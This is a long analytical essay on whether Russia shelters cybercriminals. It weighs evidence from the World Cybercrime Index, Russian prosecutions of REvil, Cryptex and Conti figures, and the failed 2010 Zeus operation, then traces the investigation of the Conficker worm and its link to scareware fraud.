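If criminals follow the rule, Russia should have few victims even if many cybercriminals live there. The best-known attempt to measure where offenders live is the World Cybercrime Index. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, surveyed 92 investigators and intelligence specialists between March and October 2021. For each of five types of profit-driven cybercrime, the experts named up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country's offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. The score for one type of crime is

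score = average rating × (experts naming the country ÷ 92) × 10

If half the experts named a country and rated it 8 on average, it would score 40 out of 100. Under this formula, a country can't rank highly just because two or three experts gave it top marks.

Russia had the highest overall score, 58.39, followed by Ukraine with 36.44 and China with 27.86. For attacks and extortion, the category that includes ransomware, Russia scored 81.34, Ukraine 50.76 and the United States 17.68. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* cites a finding that hackers linked to Russia received 74% of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021. Many criminals therefore live in Russia and speak its language, which should make Russian companies easy targets.

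The index measures the opinions of 92 experts, not the number of offences. Of these experts, 39 were from Europe, 27 from North America and only 3 from South America, and the survey was in English. Bruce and colleagues found that experts tended to rate their own countries slightly higher, but a shared assumption about Russia would be harder to detect because there is no independent count to compare the ratings with. The survey also closed four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it doesn't reflect how the war has changed the underground. The scores alone cannot test the rule against domestic targets because they contain no information about victims.

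A count of Russian ransomware victims in 2025 and 2026 would be a more direct test, but public trackers are a poor source for one. They rely mainly on the websites where gangs name victims, and a gang that has broken its own programme's rule has good reason not to name the victim. Trackers can also put a victim in the wrong country. Ransomware.live warns that its locations are usually a company's registered headquarters, so an attack on Eriell's Moscow office would probably count as Uzbek. A low figure for Russia could therefore mean that gangs follow the rule or that nobody published the attacks.

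Some Russian organisations have been victims. The Record describes DarkGaboon, a group that has attacked Russian companies with a version of the LockBit ransomware and whose members are probably fluent in Russian. Hackers also reportedly used LockBit against the largest dairy plant in southern Siberia, shortly after its owner sent drones and other aid to Russian soldiers. LockBit's source code and the tool for building it have leaked, so an attacker can use the malware without joining LockBit's programme or accepting its rules. Recorded Future found that most of the 236 new ransomware variants it identified between January and September 2025 came from such leaked code. As that share grows, fewer attackers have to follow the rule against domestic targets.

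### Punishment for attacking Russians

Lurk is the best-known gang to have broken the rule. According to Rodeheffer, it infected tens of thousands of Russian devices from 2011 to 2016, partly by planting malicious banners on websites that bank employees visited. It stole the 3 billion roubles mentioned above. Russian police eventually arrested its members, and a court jailed 21 of them in 2022.

DFRLab, by contrast, describes Lurk as focused on foreign targets, and notes that one member had published material alleging that the FSB recruited the hackers to break into the US Democratic Party's systems. The thefts from Russian banks are enough to explain the prosecution, but a gang that embarrassed the security services might have faced prison even without them.

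DFRLab reports that in most of the publicised arrests of cybercriminals in Russia, the suspects had stolen from Russians or targeted them. The risk of arrest for attacking Russians also depends on how many gangs do it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 gangs attacked Russians, and police arrested eight of those 50 and two of the other 950, the risk would be 16% for gangs that attack Russians and about 0.2% for the rest. If only a small minority of gangs attack Russians and still account for most arrests, attacking Russians must be much more dangerous than avoiding them. Publicity may exaggerate the difference, because Russian police have more reason to announce an arrest that helps Russian victims.

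Avoiding domestic targets does not guarantee safety. In February 2022 Russia's Interior Ministry arrested six people in Perm who had run shops selling payment card data stolen from Americans, with no sign that any of the cards were Russian. Later reporting cited by DFRLab found that many customers were Russians hiding purchases from financial regulators, which would have given the state its own reason to act against the shops. KrebsOnSecurity wrote in June 2026 that successful criminals in Russia are usually safe if they spare Russians, occasionally bribe the right people and do not travel abroad. Sparing domestic targets is therefore only one condition of protection, and officials can demand more.

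### Ukraine after the invasion

Before 2022, Russian-language programmes generally spared Ukraine along with Russia, partly because many of their members lived there. Russia's invasion divided the programmes' members. Conti, a large Russia-based gang, promised to retaliate against anyone who attacked Russian infrastructure, and within days someone leaked its internal chats. SC Media attributed the leak to a pro-Ukrainian affiliate, while Rodeheffer presents anger among Ukrainian members as one possible explanation. LockBit, by contrast, said it would not attack Western infrastructure and pointed out that its members included both Russians and Ukrainians.

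Early in the war, the feared wave of criminal attacks on Ukraine was muted, according to the Express Tribune's *Russian ransomware attacks on Ukraine muted by leaks, insurance woes*, which drew on Reuters interviews. It is less clear whether programmes later removed Ukraine from their lists of off-limits countries. Recorded Future's 2025 account refers only to "CIS countries", and the criminals who write these rules may or may not still count Ukraine, which never ratified the CIS charter, as one.

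Less organised hackers showed no such restraint. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) examined 274,963 website defacements, in which an intruder replaces a site's content, usually to make a point or show off. Of these, 4,340 hit Russian sites and 1,559 hit Ukrainian ones, with high numbers on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and on 26 February. Defacers seldom earn money from an attack and can live anywhere, so many of them had no income to protect and did not depend on Russia's tolerance.

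The change is clearest among Ukrainian criminals. Rodeheffer reports that tens of thousands of scammers in Ukraine now defraud Russians, many from call centres in the city of Dnipro. In the summer of 2023, independent media counted 28 attempted arson attacks on Russian military sites in five days, all by middle-aged women or pensioners whom call-centre fraudsters had deceived. Ukrainian and Russian police largely stopped cooperating after 2014, so a Russian victim's complaint no longer leads to a Ukrainian arrest. Each country now gives some shelter to criminals who attack the other.

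### Does a Russian keyboard protect a computer?

If malware exits when it finds a Russian keyboard, a company outside Russia might protect itself by installing one. KrebsOnSecurity recommended this in 2021 as a free extra precaution, while warning that much malware ignores location. Lance James, the founder of Unit221B, wrote a two-line script that adds the Russian entry to the Windows registry without installing a keyboard. Keysight's *Playing Russian Roulette with a Russian Keyboard* (2021) was more sceptical and compared relying on the trick to crossing a road with one's eyes shut.

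The trick can work against malware that makes the check, but a computer's owner cannot know in advance whether the next attack will use such malware. The security firm Mandiant had already analysed a version of DarkSide that did not make the check. An affiliate working by hand can also see whose network he has entered, and could switch to a version without the check.

Nixon's argument for installing a Russian keyboard depends on many people doing it. If enough foreign computers appeared to be Russian, she argued, hackers would have to give up either income or legal protection. That would hurt gangs that rely on keyboard settings, but they could check the internet address or the company's name instead. Installing the keyboard is easy enough to be worth trying on an ordinary Windows computer, but it cannot replace backups and security updates.

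## When does Russia arrest its own cybercriminals?

Russian officials can still recruit, demand protection money from or arrest a hacker who spares Russian victims. The best-known account of these relations is a series of three reports by Recorded Future. The first, *Dark Covenant* (2021), distinguishes three kinds of relationship: direct links between criminals and the intelligence services, indirect affiliations, and tacit agreement.

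Maksim Yakubets, the Russian head of the ransomware gang Evil Corp, illustrates all three kinds of relationship with the state. The US Treasury says he was working for the FSB by 2017, which would be a direct link. He is also the son-in-law of an influential former FSB official, according to DFRLab, which is an indirect affiliation. By 2021 the United States was offering $5 million for information leading to his arrest, and he was still free in Russia, which suggests tacit agreement.

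Tacit agreement is the hardest of the three to establish, because police everywhere leave many crimes unpunished. Recorded Future reasons that Russia's surveillance is good enough to find these criminals and shut them down, so a failure to punish them indicates tolerance or approval. But Germany's police fail to clear about two-thirds of domestic cybercrimes, and this isn't taken as a sign that Germany approves of them. Recorded Future's inference is much stronger for someone like Yakubets, whose name and photograph the FBI has published.

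### The claim of active management

In *Dark Covenant 3.0*, Recorded Future argues that since 2023 the Russian state has moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them. On this view, the authorities make a public example of some and shield others who supply intelligence or have diplomatic value. That would make Russia a conditional safe haven, where protection depends on the state's interests.

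The company sells information about such threats, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also relies partly on leaked chats and forum posts, whose writers may boast about connections they don't have. It acknowledges that the events it describes indicate Russian priorities but don't prove them. Although it calls the change measurable, it argues from individual cases and doesn't compare arrest rates before and after 2023.

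The report's choice of cases is also a problem, because it concentrates on people and services targeted from May 2024 by Operation Endgame, a Western police campaign against ransomware suppliers. Any Russian arrest in that group was likely to follow Western action, whether or not that action caused it.

The theory is also hard to disprove, because an arrest can count as management, a failure to arrest as protection, and a light sentence as evidence that the prosecution was for show. The theory is informative only if it predicts which cybercriminals Russia will arrest more accurately than the simpler rule that Russia arrests those who harm Russians.

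### The joint investigation of 2008 to 2010

Operation Trident Breach, the FBI's case against the gang that used the Zeus malware, shows how Russia behaved when it had promised to help. The FBI's Omaha office began the case in 2008. According to MIT Technology Review, the investigation had three main targets: Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian who wrote Zeus; his Ukrainian customer Penchukov; and Yakubets, who moved the stolen money through thousands of accomplices and front companies.

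The FBI needed Russian and Ukrainian officers to meet in person. Its lead agent, Jim Craig, heard in Kyiv that no FSB agents had been in Ukraine since the Orange Revolution of 2004. Four FSB agents met him at a hotel there and offered to bring FBI agents into Russia to look at suspects. In June 2010, about 20 officers from several countries met at a mansion outside Kyiv that belonged to the SBU's director. They went through the suspects one by one and assigned each agency its part in the raids.

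The Americans already had reason for doubt, because the Russians had tried early in the investigation to steer them away from Bogachev's identity. The FSB fell silent on the day of the raids, and Russian officers did not search Yakubets's property in Moscow until weeks later. Craig says they shared only a fraction of what the FBI had asked for. Police in Ukraine, Britain and the United States arrested dozens of lower-level members, but all three main targets escaped.

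Some Ukrainian officials blamed Alexander Khodakovsky, who commanded the SBU unit that carried out the Donetsk raids. A former SBU officer told MIT Technology Review that Khodakovsky's job let him warn suspects before searches. Khodakovsky joined the Russian-backed separatists in 2014. Penchukov also had political connections, since a son of President Viktor Yanukovych was godfather to Penchukov's daughter.

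Both Russian targets seem to have become useful to the state. By about 2013, researchers at the Dutch company Fox-IT had noticed Bogachev's malware searching infected computers for information about the armed forces and intelligence agencies of countries such as Georgia and Ukraine. Yakubets reportedly worked for the FSB later still. The FSB may have been protecting men it already used in 2010, or it may have recruited them afterwards, using the FBI's own files to decide whom to approach. In 2021, some American officials feared that Moscow would treat requests for help as recruiting opportunities.

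Either way, the case weakens the claim that Russia only passively tolerated its hackers until 2023. More than a decade earlier, the FSB was choosing which suspects to discuss and what to withhold.

### REvil

The arrests of REvil members are the clearest example of Russia acting after American pressure. The FSB announced them on 14 January 2022, saying it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members at the request of the American authorities. Recorded Future dates the arrests to 2023 and says the men received suspended sentences, but neither detail matches the Russian record. The 2023 date may come from a separate REvil-related arrest that November, which members of another gang mentioned in leaked chats.

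The punishment was also harsher than a suspended sentence. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court in the city sentenced four more to five years and released them for time served. Russian law counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so their 41 months in custody amounted to just over five years.

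The REvil charges concerned malware and trading in payment card data, not the ransomware attacks that had made the group famous. This may have been a deliberate favour, but it may also reflect a lack of evidence, since the victims were abroad and American cooperation with Russia on cybercrime collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine.

The timing of the arrests suggests a political motive. They came six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, and Nershi and Grossman note that many observers saw them as an attempt to gain leverage over Western governments. But Russia held the men for more than three years, even after relations broke down, and convicted at least eight, which suggests the arrests were more than a gesture.

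### Cryptex, UAPS and Aeza

In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency belonging to three money-laundering services, including the exchange Cryptex and the payment system UAPS. The United States also sanctioned Sergey Ivanov, the Russian who allegedly ran them. About a week later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, announced its own case. It said nearly 100 people had been detained and roubles worth $16 million had been seized.

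Recorded Future argues that a week is too short to prepare an operation of this size across several regions. It concludes that the Russians had been watching Ivanov for some time and acted when leaving him alone became a greater liability. The point about preparation time is convincing, but a long investigation could already have been close to arrests, in which case the Western seizures would have forced the Russians to move before suspects destroyed evidence.

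Ivanov was in pre-trial detention in December 2024, and at least two other suspects were under house arrest. If convicted, they may receive sentences similar to the one in a comparable case. In November 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Artem Tunin to four years in prison for organising KiberPay, an illegal payment system that cashed out money for unlicensed casinos, according to РАПСИ's *Организатор KiberPay получил 4 года за обналичивание средств нелегальных казино* (2026).

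The company explains the Cryptex arrests by arguing that money launderers are expendable because they provide little intelligence. The arrests at Aeza, a Russian hosting company, complicate this explanation because Aeza had been useful to the state. It had hosted part of Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, and had its headquarters in the former centre of the Wagner mercenary group. Russian police still arrested its chief executive and a co-founder in April 2025 for allegedly hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market used by dealers in Russia.

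### Conti and Trickbot

The strongest evidence that Russia protects cybercriminals concerns the leaders of Conti and Trickbot, two closely linked gangs. German police identified Vitalii Kovalev as "Stern", the leader of both, and European authorities put him and three other alleged Trickbot members on the EU's most wanted list. As of September 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four.

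Leaked chats suggest that some cybercriminals may avoid arrest because they have ties to Russian intelligence. In one chat, a developer of another malware family claimed that Trickbot's leader had links to the FSB. A senior member called "Professor" described contacts in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19, and he supplied a list to the GRU, the military intelligence agency. According to Nershi and Grossman, the FSB also asked Conti to hack a journalistic organisation, and Conti's leaders did so and gave the FSB what they found.

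Other evidence is weaker. Recorded Future cites a researcher's claim that a member of the Russian parliament flew to Dubai with Conti members and probably protected them. Sharing a private flight suggests that they knew one another, but it does not show that the politician intervened with the police on the Conti members' behalf.

Some members of the group were reportedly detained. Russian media reported the arrest of Fyodor Andreev, an alleged Trickbot member, in July 2024, two months after German police had named him. Another Conti member told an associate that September that he had been released from custody. Recorded Future treats such brief detentions as harassment that gives officials leverage. Another possible explanation is that detectives opened a case and someone more powerful stopped it.

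### Matveev and Ermakov

The case of Mikhail Matveev, known as Wazawaka, fits the theory less well. American prosecutors charged him in 2023 over ransomware attacks on targets that included the police in Washington, D.C. Engadget's *Russia arrests ransomware attacker Wazawaka* says Russian state media reported in 2024 that prosecutors in Kaliningrad had sent a programmer's case to court, accusing him of creating malware. An anonymous source identified the programmer as Matveev. His known victims were foreign, so the rule about sparing Russians should have protected him from prosecution. No verdict appears to be public.

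A Russian court sentenced Aleksandr Ermakov in 2024 to two years of restricted freedom, served at home under limits on movement, for creating and distributing malware, according to Вечерняя Москва's *Хакера, с которым спутали россиянина в Армении, осудили в России* (2026), which cites the newspaper Izvestia. The sentence drew almost no attention abroad. Ermakov appears to be the man whom Australia sanctioned in January 2024 over the theft of records from Medibank, a health insurer. If so, Russia convicted a suspect in one of Australia's worst data breaches without publicizing it, which fits poorly with the claim that it stages arrests for foreign audiences.

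The table sets out the main cases.

| Suspects | Main target | Known use to the state | Outcome in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil members | Foreign companies | None | At least eight convicted; sentences of 4.5 to 6 years |
| Cryptex and UAPS | Laundering for criminals, including ransomware gangs | None | Nearly 100 detentions; leader in custody in December 2024 |
| Aeza executives | Hosting for criminals, allegedly including a Russian drug market | Hosted pro-Kremlin disinformation | Arrests in April 2025 |
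| Conti and Trickbot leaders | Foreign companies and public bodies | Information and at least one hack for intelligence services | No known action against four named men by September 2025 |
| Mikhail Matveev | American police and health organisations | None | Case sent to court in 2024 |
| Aleksandr Ermakov | Probably an Australian insurer | None | Two years' restricted freedom |

The pattern fits Recorded Future's theory fairly well, since the suspects with the best-documented intelligence ties are the ones Russia left alone. But the third column depends on what has leaked, so "None" means that no link has become public. Conti's leaked messages cover two years, and no comparable archive exists for Cryptex or Matveev. If REvil's members had also done favours for the FSB, the pattern would largely disappear.

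### Are the sentences unusually light?

Recorded Future believes light sentences signal to hackers that attacking foreigners carries little risk. Testing this requires knowing how Russian courts handle ordinary hacking cases.

Russian sentences for hacking are often mild. In October 2026, courts in Krasnodar gave two men restricted freedom, one for 20 months and the other for two years, according to Российская газета's *Суд вынес приговор второму фигуранту громкого дела хакеров на Кубани* (2026). They had used malware to take over people's devices and shop at their expense, and the FSB caught them. A court in Irkutsk gave only three months of restricted freedom to a man whose malware opened thousands of users' accounts, according to РАПСИ's *Хакеру назначили ограничение свободы за доступ к тысячам чужих устройств* (2026). Ermakov's two years at home seem normal compared with these sentences,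 although some of the victims in these cases may also have been foreign.

Russian courts are much harsher when a crime touches the state or the drug trade. Alexander Zverev led a group that sold personal data, some of it from Interior Ministry databases, and forged documents. He fled, but Indonesia arrested him in 2022 and then extradited him to Russia. Российская газета's *Вступил в силу приговор лидеру киберпреступников на Кубани* (2026) puts his final sentence at seven years and ten months. KP.RU's *Создателя даркнет-платформы Hydra приговорили к 10 годам колонии* reports that a court in Perm sentenced one of the creators of Hydra, a vast online drug market, to ten years.

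American courts sometimes give cybercriminals shorter sentences than Russian courts do. Oleksii Lytvynenko, the Ukrainian whom Ireland extradited in the Conti case, received four years from an American court in September 2026, less than any of the eight REvil defendants, according to РАПСИ's *В США украинский хакер получил 4 года тюрьмы* (2026). The comparison is rough because the roles and charges differed, but it suggests that living in Russia benefits cybercriminals mainly by reducing their chance of arrest rather than by shortening their sentences.

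### Protection for sale

Some cybercriminals pay officials to avoid arrest. According to DFRLab, Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB counterintelligence officer in Perm, discovered in 2016 that people in the city were selling stolen American card data. He asked them for a bribe and took about $1.7 million. He acquired expensive cars, property and 100 gold bars. After their arrest in 2022, the sellers told Interior Ministry investigators about him.

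In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison and fined him 320 million roubles. His lawyers had argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had never provided the protection he sold. DFRLab takes this defence as a sign that such payments are normal. It is weak evidence of that, since defence lawyers naturally argue for a lesser offence, and the court rejected the argument.

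DFRLab explains the sentence by arguing that the FSB had little reason to rescue a provincial officer who had failed his clients. If he had gone unpunished, other criminals might have stopped paying for protection. This is possible, but the facts also fit the ordinary explanation that a rival agency found the gold and the FSB could not easily explain it away.

Police who investigate cybercrime have also been convicted of corruption. In August 2026 a Moscow court jailed three former officers, two of them from the Interior Ministry's cybercrime department, for 12 to 14 years. The Insider's *Троих экс-сотрудников полиции приговорили к 12–14 годам по делу о хищении активов* describes how they forged a judge's order to freeze customers' accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, then lifted the freeze and had the money transferred to an accomplice. The court convicted all three of taking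 bribes, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Экс-полицейские в Москве получили до 14 лет колонии за хищения с криптобиржи*. Their victims could complain in Russia, and one from St Petersburg did after the officers tried to take 24.8 million roubles from him.

### Ransomware before elections

If the Russian state directed ransomware gangs, their attacks should follow its political interests. Nershi and Grossman's study is the main attempt to test this, and it found more attacks by Russia-based groups before elections. There is little else to compare it with. In Lawfare's *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets*, Smeets, a political scientist, says there were no international relations articles on ransomware in his field when he began his book.

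Nershi and Grossman collected victims' names from the websites where gangs publish stolen data, and added a security company's list. This gave them 4,194 victims of 55 groups between May 2019 and May 2022. They classed eight groups as based in Russia, and these accounted for 1,910 of the victims. The other 47 groups were based elsewhere or had no known origin, so some of them may also have been based in Russia.

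For the election test, they took the six countries with the most victims and counted attacks in each country on each day, which produced 4,914 observations. The model is, in simplified form,

attacks = b × (election soon) + country effect + month effect + error

"Election soon" equals 1 on days within a chosen period before a national election and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for the United States always having more victims than Italy, and the month effect accounts for periods when attacks rose everywhere. After these adjustments, b is the number of extra attacks per day before an election.

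Nershi and Grossman estimated that Russia-based groups carried out 0.27 more attacks per day in the month before an election, or roughly one extra attack every four days. The estimate was 0.41 for the last two months before an election and 0.42 for the last three. Their paper describes the first figure as a 26.6% increase in the chance of an attack, but the model counts attacks. In a separate model of whether a country had at least one attack on a given day, the chance rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

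For the other groups, b was 0.21, 0.22 and 0.17, and none of these was statistically significant. This does not establish that the two sets of groups behaved differently. Over two months, the gap between them is 0.19 attacks per day (0.41 − 0.22). Treating the two estimates as independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.083² + 0.161²) ≈ 0.18

A gap about the size of its standard error can easily arise by chance. The results for at least one attack are more persuasive, because that gap is about twice its standard error over two months and 2.7 times over three.

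Even so, the data contain only five elections. Canada and Germany voted six days apart, and Italy's was a presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote instead of the public. Standard errors are also unreliable when the data are grouped into only six countries.

A real increase could also have happened without direction by the state. Nershi and Grossman suggest that hackers whom Russia hires for political operations may reuse the same break-in methods to make money for themselves. They also expected groups with state support to attack richer companies, but found no significant difference in victims' assets. That test covered only the 31% of victims they could match to company records.

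Stanford FSI's *New Paper*, which summarises a later version of the study, adds that companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months. Retaliation is a plausible motive, but many of these companies were large Western multinationals, which attract extortionists anyway. Daily attacks fell after the invasion, perhaps because the state enlisted some operators for the war or because the war disrupted the gangs, as it did Conti. From more than 60,000 leaked messages, the researchers concluded that Conti generally operated independently of the state but cooperated with it on at least one operation.

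### Moscow's position

Russia denies that it shelters cybercriminals and blames the United States for the lack of cooperation. After meeting Biden in Geneva in June 2021, Putin said that Russia had fully answered 12 American requests about cyberattacks since the start of 2020, while the United States had left 80 Russian requests unanswered. The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, was quoted a week later as saying that the agency would work with the Americans to find hackers. In April 2022 a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel for discussing cybersecurity.

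The REvil arrests give this account some support, since Russia acted on an American request. Washington also had its own reasons to stop talking after February 2022. But the breakdown in talks cannot explain the FSB's silence in 2010, and Russia does not need American permission to question Kovalev. German police have published his name, and Russia's Criminal Code allows it to prosecute citizens for crimes against foreigners.

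### Four explanations and the arrests of late 2026

The evidence could reflect direction by the state, protection bought from officials, rivalry between agencies or weak police.

Weak policing is the least convincing explanation for the leaders' freedom. In October 2026 Russian police detained three suspected members of a group called DataSuckers after the theft of customer records from the Dodo Pizza chain. *Moscow police detain suspected DataSuckers hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites a Russian news outlet's report that one suspect, aged 19, had exposed his internet address while opening the stolen data, and that police traced him to his home in Barnaul. Police who can do this can find a man whose name and photograph are on a most wanted list, though they may still struggle to build a case when all the victims and witnesses are abroad.

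Rivalry between agencies explains some of the stranger cases. The Interior Ministry's arrest of the Perm card sellers exposed an FSB officer, and the Investigative Committee, rather than the FSB, acted against Cryptex. Some Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware while the police were on the Americans' side. If they were right, a hacker's risk of arrest depended partly on which agency noticed him first.

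It is hard to tell whether a criminal is protected because he pays officials or because he is useful to the state, since one official can take both money and information. Professor, for example, had contacts in the SVR, but Recorded Future cannot tell from his messages whether he was their informant or paid them to avoid arrest. There is less evidence that the state centrally directs cybercriminals. The Conti chats show occasional requests and favours, and most of the group's work was ordinary extortion for profit.

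Recorded Future predicted in 2025 that over the next six to twelve months Russia would keep arresting launderers and hosting companies while sparing operators with intelligence value. The arrests of late 2026 came slightly after that period, and they do little to show whether its theory or the rule about domestic targets is right, because both predict arrests when a group attacks Russian as well as foreign companies. DataSuckers had attacked companies in both Russia and Ukraine. On 2 November 2026 the Interior Ministry announced that it had broken up "Vasya Grek", a group that sent malware to companies' accountants and stole more than 660,000 roubles from one of them. CNews's *В России арестованы хакеры из группировки «Вася Грек»* (2026) reports that the group hit Russian and foreign companies, and that the security company Kaspersky had counted over 100 attempted attacks in Russia, Belarus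 and Kazakhstan that year. The alleged organiser was put under house arrest, and two accomplices only had to promise not to leave town.

Ukraine offers a sharper contrast. That same month, after an investigation of more than two years, its police and the FBI announced action against a ransomware group that had extorted more than $40.5 million from at least 28 companies and included former Conti associates. Help Net Security's *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (2026) reports 66 simultaneous searches and four key members in custody. Ukrainian officials let the FBI's main target disappear in 2010, so a host state's behaviour can change a great deal in 16 years. Ukraine now depends on American support in its war with Russia and has strong reasons to cooperate. Russia has no comparable reason. Prosecuting Kovalev for attacks on foreign companies would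 be much stronger evidence of a change there than another arrest of someone who robbed Russians.

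## Why has nobody been convicted of writing Conficker, despite Microsoft's reward?

Ukraine was also the suspected home of whoever wrote Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from November 2008. In February 2009 Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about those responsible. The public record shows no charges or convictions for writing the worm. American courts did imprison two men for a fraud that the FBI linked to a version of Conficker, and some accounts say one of them was punished for the worm itself.

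### Clues in the code

Researchers often catch worms with honeypots, which are unprotected computers left online to attract malware. In *The last word*, the journalist Mark Bowden describes how Phillip Porras of SRI International, a Californian research institute, first saw Conficker in a honeypot on 20 November 2008. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used, so it spread among computers whose owners had not installed it.

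Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analyzed Conficker's first two versions, A and B, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. They report that version A avoided Ukraine in two ways. It skipped Ukrainian internet addresses when it looked for new victims, and if it landed on a computer set to a Ukrainian keyboard, it exited without infecting it. Version B, which appeared at the end of December 2008, did neither.

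The infection counts changed too. Ukraine was not among the seven countries with the most addresses infected by A, but it came fifth for B, with 146,000. Porras and colleagues think A's checks had protected some Ukrainian and Russian computers. But the checks did not cover Russian keyboards or addresses, so they cannot explain much of the Russian change. B also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, which may account for part of the increase in both countries.

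Other malware had similar exit checks. The SRI team cited the installer for Antivirus XP, a fake security product whose seller, Baka Software, had a registered location in Kyiv. Conficker's author may have lived in Ukraine and added the check to avoid the local police, but such a check is easy to copy, and someone elsewhere could have added it to mislead investigators. It is odd that B dropped the check in December, since an author who feared the Ukrainian police in November would still have had reason to fear them. Someone else may have written B. The team judged that B derived from A but warned that this did not show that the two had the same author.

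A better clue came from the way the worm received instructions. Each day, every copy of version A generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The list depended only on the date, so SRI could work it out in advance, register some of the addresses and watch infected computers connect. Version B used a different list and request format.

On 27 December 2008, one of SRI's addresses from Conficker A's list received two requests in Conficker B's format, one of them from Kyiv. No copy of A could have sent them, and no copy of B was due to contact any address before 1 January. Porras and colleagues concluded that somebody who knew B's format had made the requests by hand, or that they came from a test program combining the two versions.

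Researchers had barely noticed Conficker B by then, so few people outside the group that wrote it could have known its format. Still, another researcher might have been experimenting with an early copy, or someone abroad might have been using a computer in Kyiv. A Ukrainian internet provider could perhaps have matched the address to a customer if police had asked before it deleted its logs, but there is no public record of whether they did.

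The update system could also have provided evidence against a suspect. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), the SRI team's longer report, describes how Conficker's authors signed each update with a private cryptographic key. Infected computers used the matching public key to check the signature and discarded any update that failed. This stopped rivals from taking over the botnet by registering one of the addresses. If police had found the private key on a suspect's laptop, it would have tied him to control of the botnet far more firmly than any keyboard setting could. It would not have proved that he wrote the code, since people can copy or sell a key.

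### The link to fake antivirus software

Version A of Conficker tried every five minutes to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz. The site belonged to a programme that paid hackers to distribute its scareware, which is software that displays false virus warnings to frighten people into paying for a useless security product. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the programme was running a sales contest with a Lexus as first prize, and its best affiliates made hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.

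In 12 hours on 24 November 2008, at least 179,000 internet addresses sent the site more than 83 million requests. All the requests seem to have been for a page that did not exist, and it is not clear that any infected computer ever received scareware from the site. KrebsOnSecurity suggested that the worm's creators may have been working with the site or one of its affiliates, or may have been competitors who wanted to overwhelm the site or draw the police to it. The difference mattered for the investigation because an affiliate who expected commission would have needed an account and some way to be paid, while a saboteur would not.

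The second link is firmer. On 8 April 2009, the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab reported that some computers infected with Conficker had received the scareware Spyware Protect 2009 and Waledac, a worm that steals data and sends spam. Since Conficker accepted only signed updates, whoever held the signing key must have approved this. That person may have been selling the scareware himself or charging someone else for access to the computers. The version that installed it deleted itself on 3 May, so Conficker is known to have delivered scareware for less than a month.

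### The raids of June 2011

The FBI had kept an agent at the American embassy in Kyiv since October 2009 to help with cybercrime cases, according to Computerwoche's *Ukraine shuts down forum for malware writers*. In June 2011, the FBI announced Operation Trident Tribunal, a separate case from Trident Breach. American authorities seized 22 computers and servers in the United States, and their foreign partners took down 25 more.

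The SBU carried out 19 raids in Ukraine on 21 June and questioned 16 people, IT World Canada reports. The SBU said they had used Conficker to spread fake antivirus software. Both the FBI and the SBU put the losses at $72 million, and the FBI estimated at least 960,000 victims.

The two agencies described the crime differently. International Business Times' *Ukraine says breaks up global hacker ring, banks targeted* cites an SBU statement that a Ukrainian-led group used a virus to get into bank accounts abroad and stole the $72 million from them. In the American version, victims paid the money for worthless software. The figures fit the American version better. The average loss was about $75 per victim ($72 million ÷ 960,000), and the software cost up to $129. Thieves with access to bank accounts would probably have taken much more from each victim.

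The SBU and the FBI also differed about Conficker. The SBU made it central to the scheme, while the FBI's press material did not mention it. When KrebsOnSecurity asked, an FBI spokeswoman would say only that there were "indications" that a Conficker variant was one of the ways the scareware reached victims. This much narrower claim could be true even if the gang had only paid the worm's operators to install its scareware, as many such gangs paid affiliates.

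The SBU's claim has some credibility because the agency quoted Norman Sanders, an FBI agent in Seattle whom the security industry knew as the bureau's lead on Conficker, and said the two agencies had found that they were investigating the same people. But the SBU illustrated the news with a photograph of confiscated computers that it had already published after the Zeus raids of 2010, which may have been careless but weakens confidence in the claim. The dates also count against a central role for Conficker. American prosecutors allege that the scareware scheme began in about 2006, two years before the worm existed, and continued until the raids.

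Press reports added to the confusion by treating two gangs as one. Dark Reading's *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In Operation Trident Tribunal* explains that the operation hit two scareware rings and led to the arrest of two Latvians. Prosecutors in Minnesota accused the Latvians of a smaller fraud that caused at least $2 million in losses. The possible Conficker connection was to the larger ring, which prosecutors in Seattle were investigating.

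### Suspected, charged and convicted

Mikael Sallnert, a Swedish businessman, was the first person to go to prison for the larger scheme. Danish police arrested him in January 2012, and Denmark extradited him to the United States that March. His being in Denmark mattered because Sweden does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*, he admitted setting up credit card processing for the gang knowing that its warnings were fake. His systems handled about $5 million between August 2008 and October 2009, or 7% of the losses, which the department by then put at $71 million. The announcement does not mention Conficker.

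The second was Alexander Mihailovski, from Belarus, who also processed card payments. Austrian police arrested him in Vienna in late 2015, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to four years in January 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017). That announcement does not mention Conficker either.

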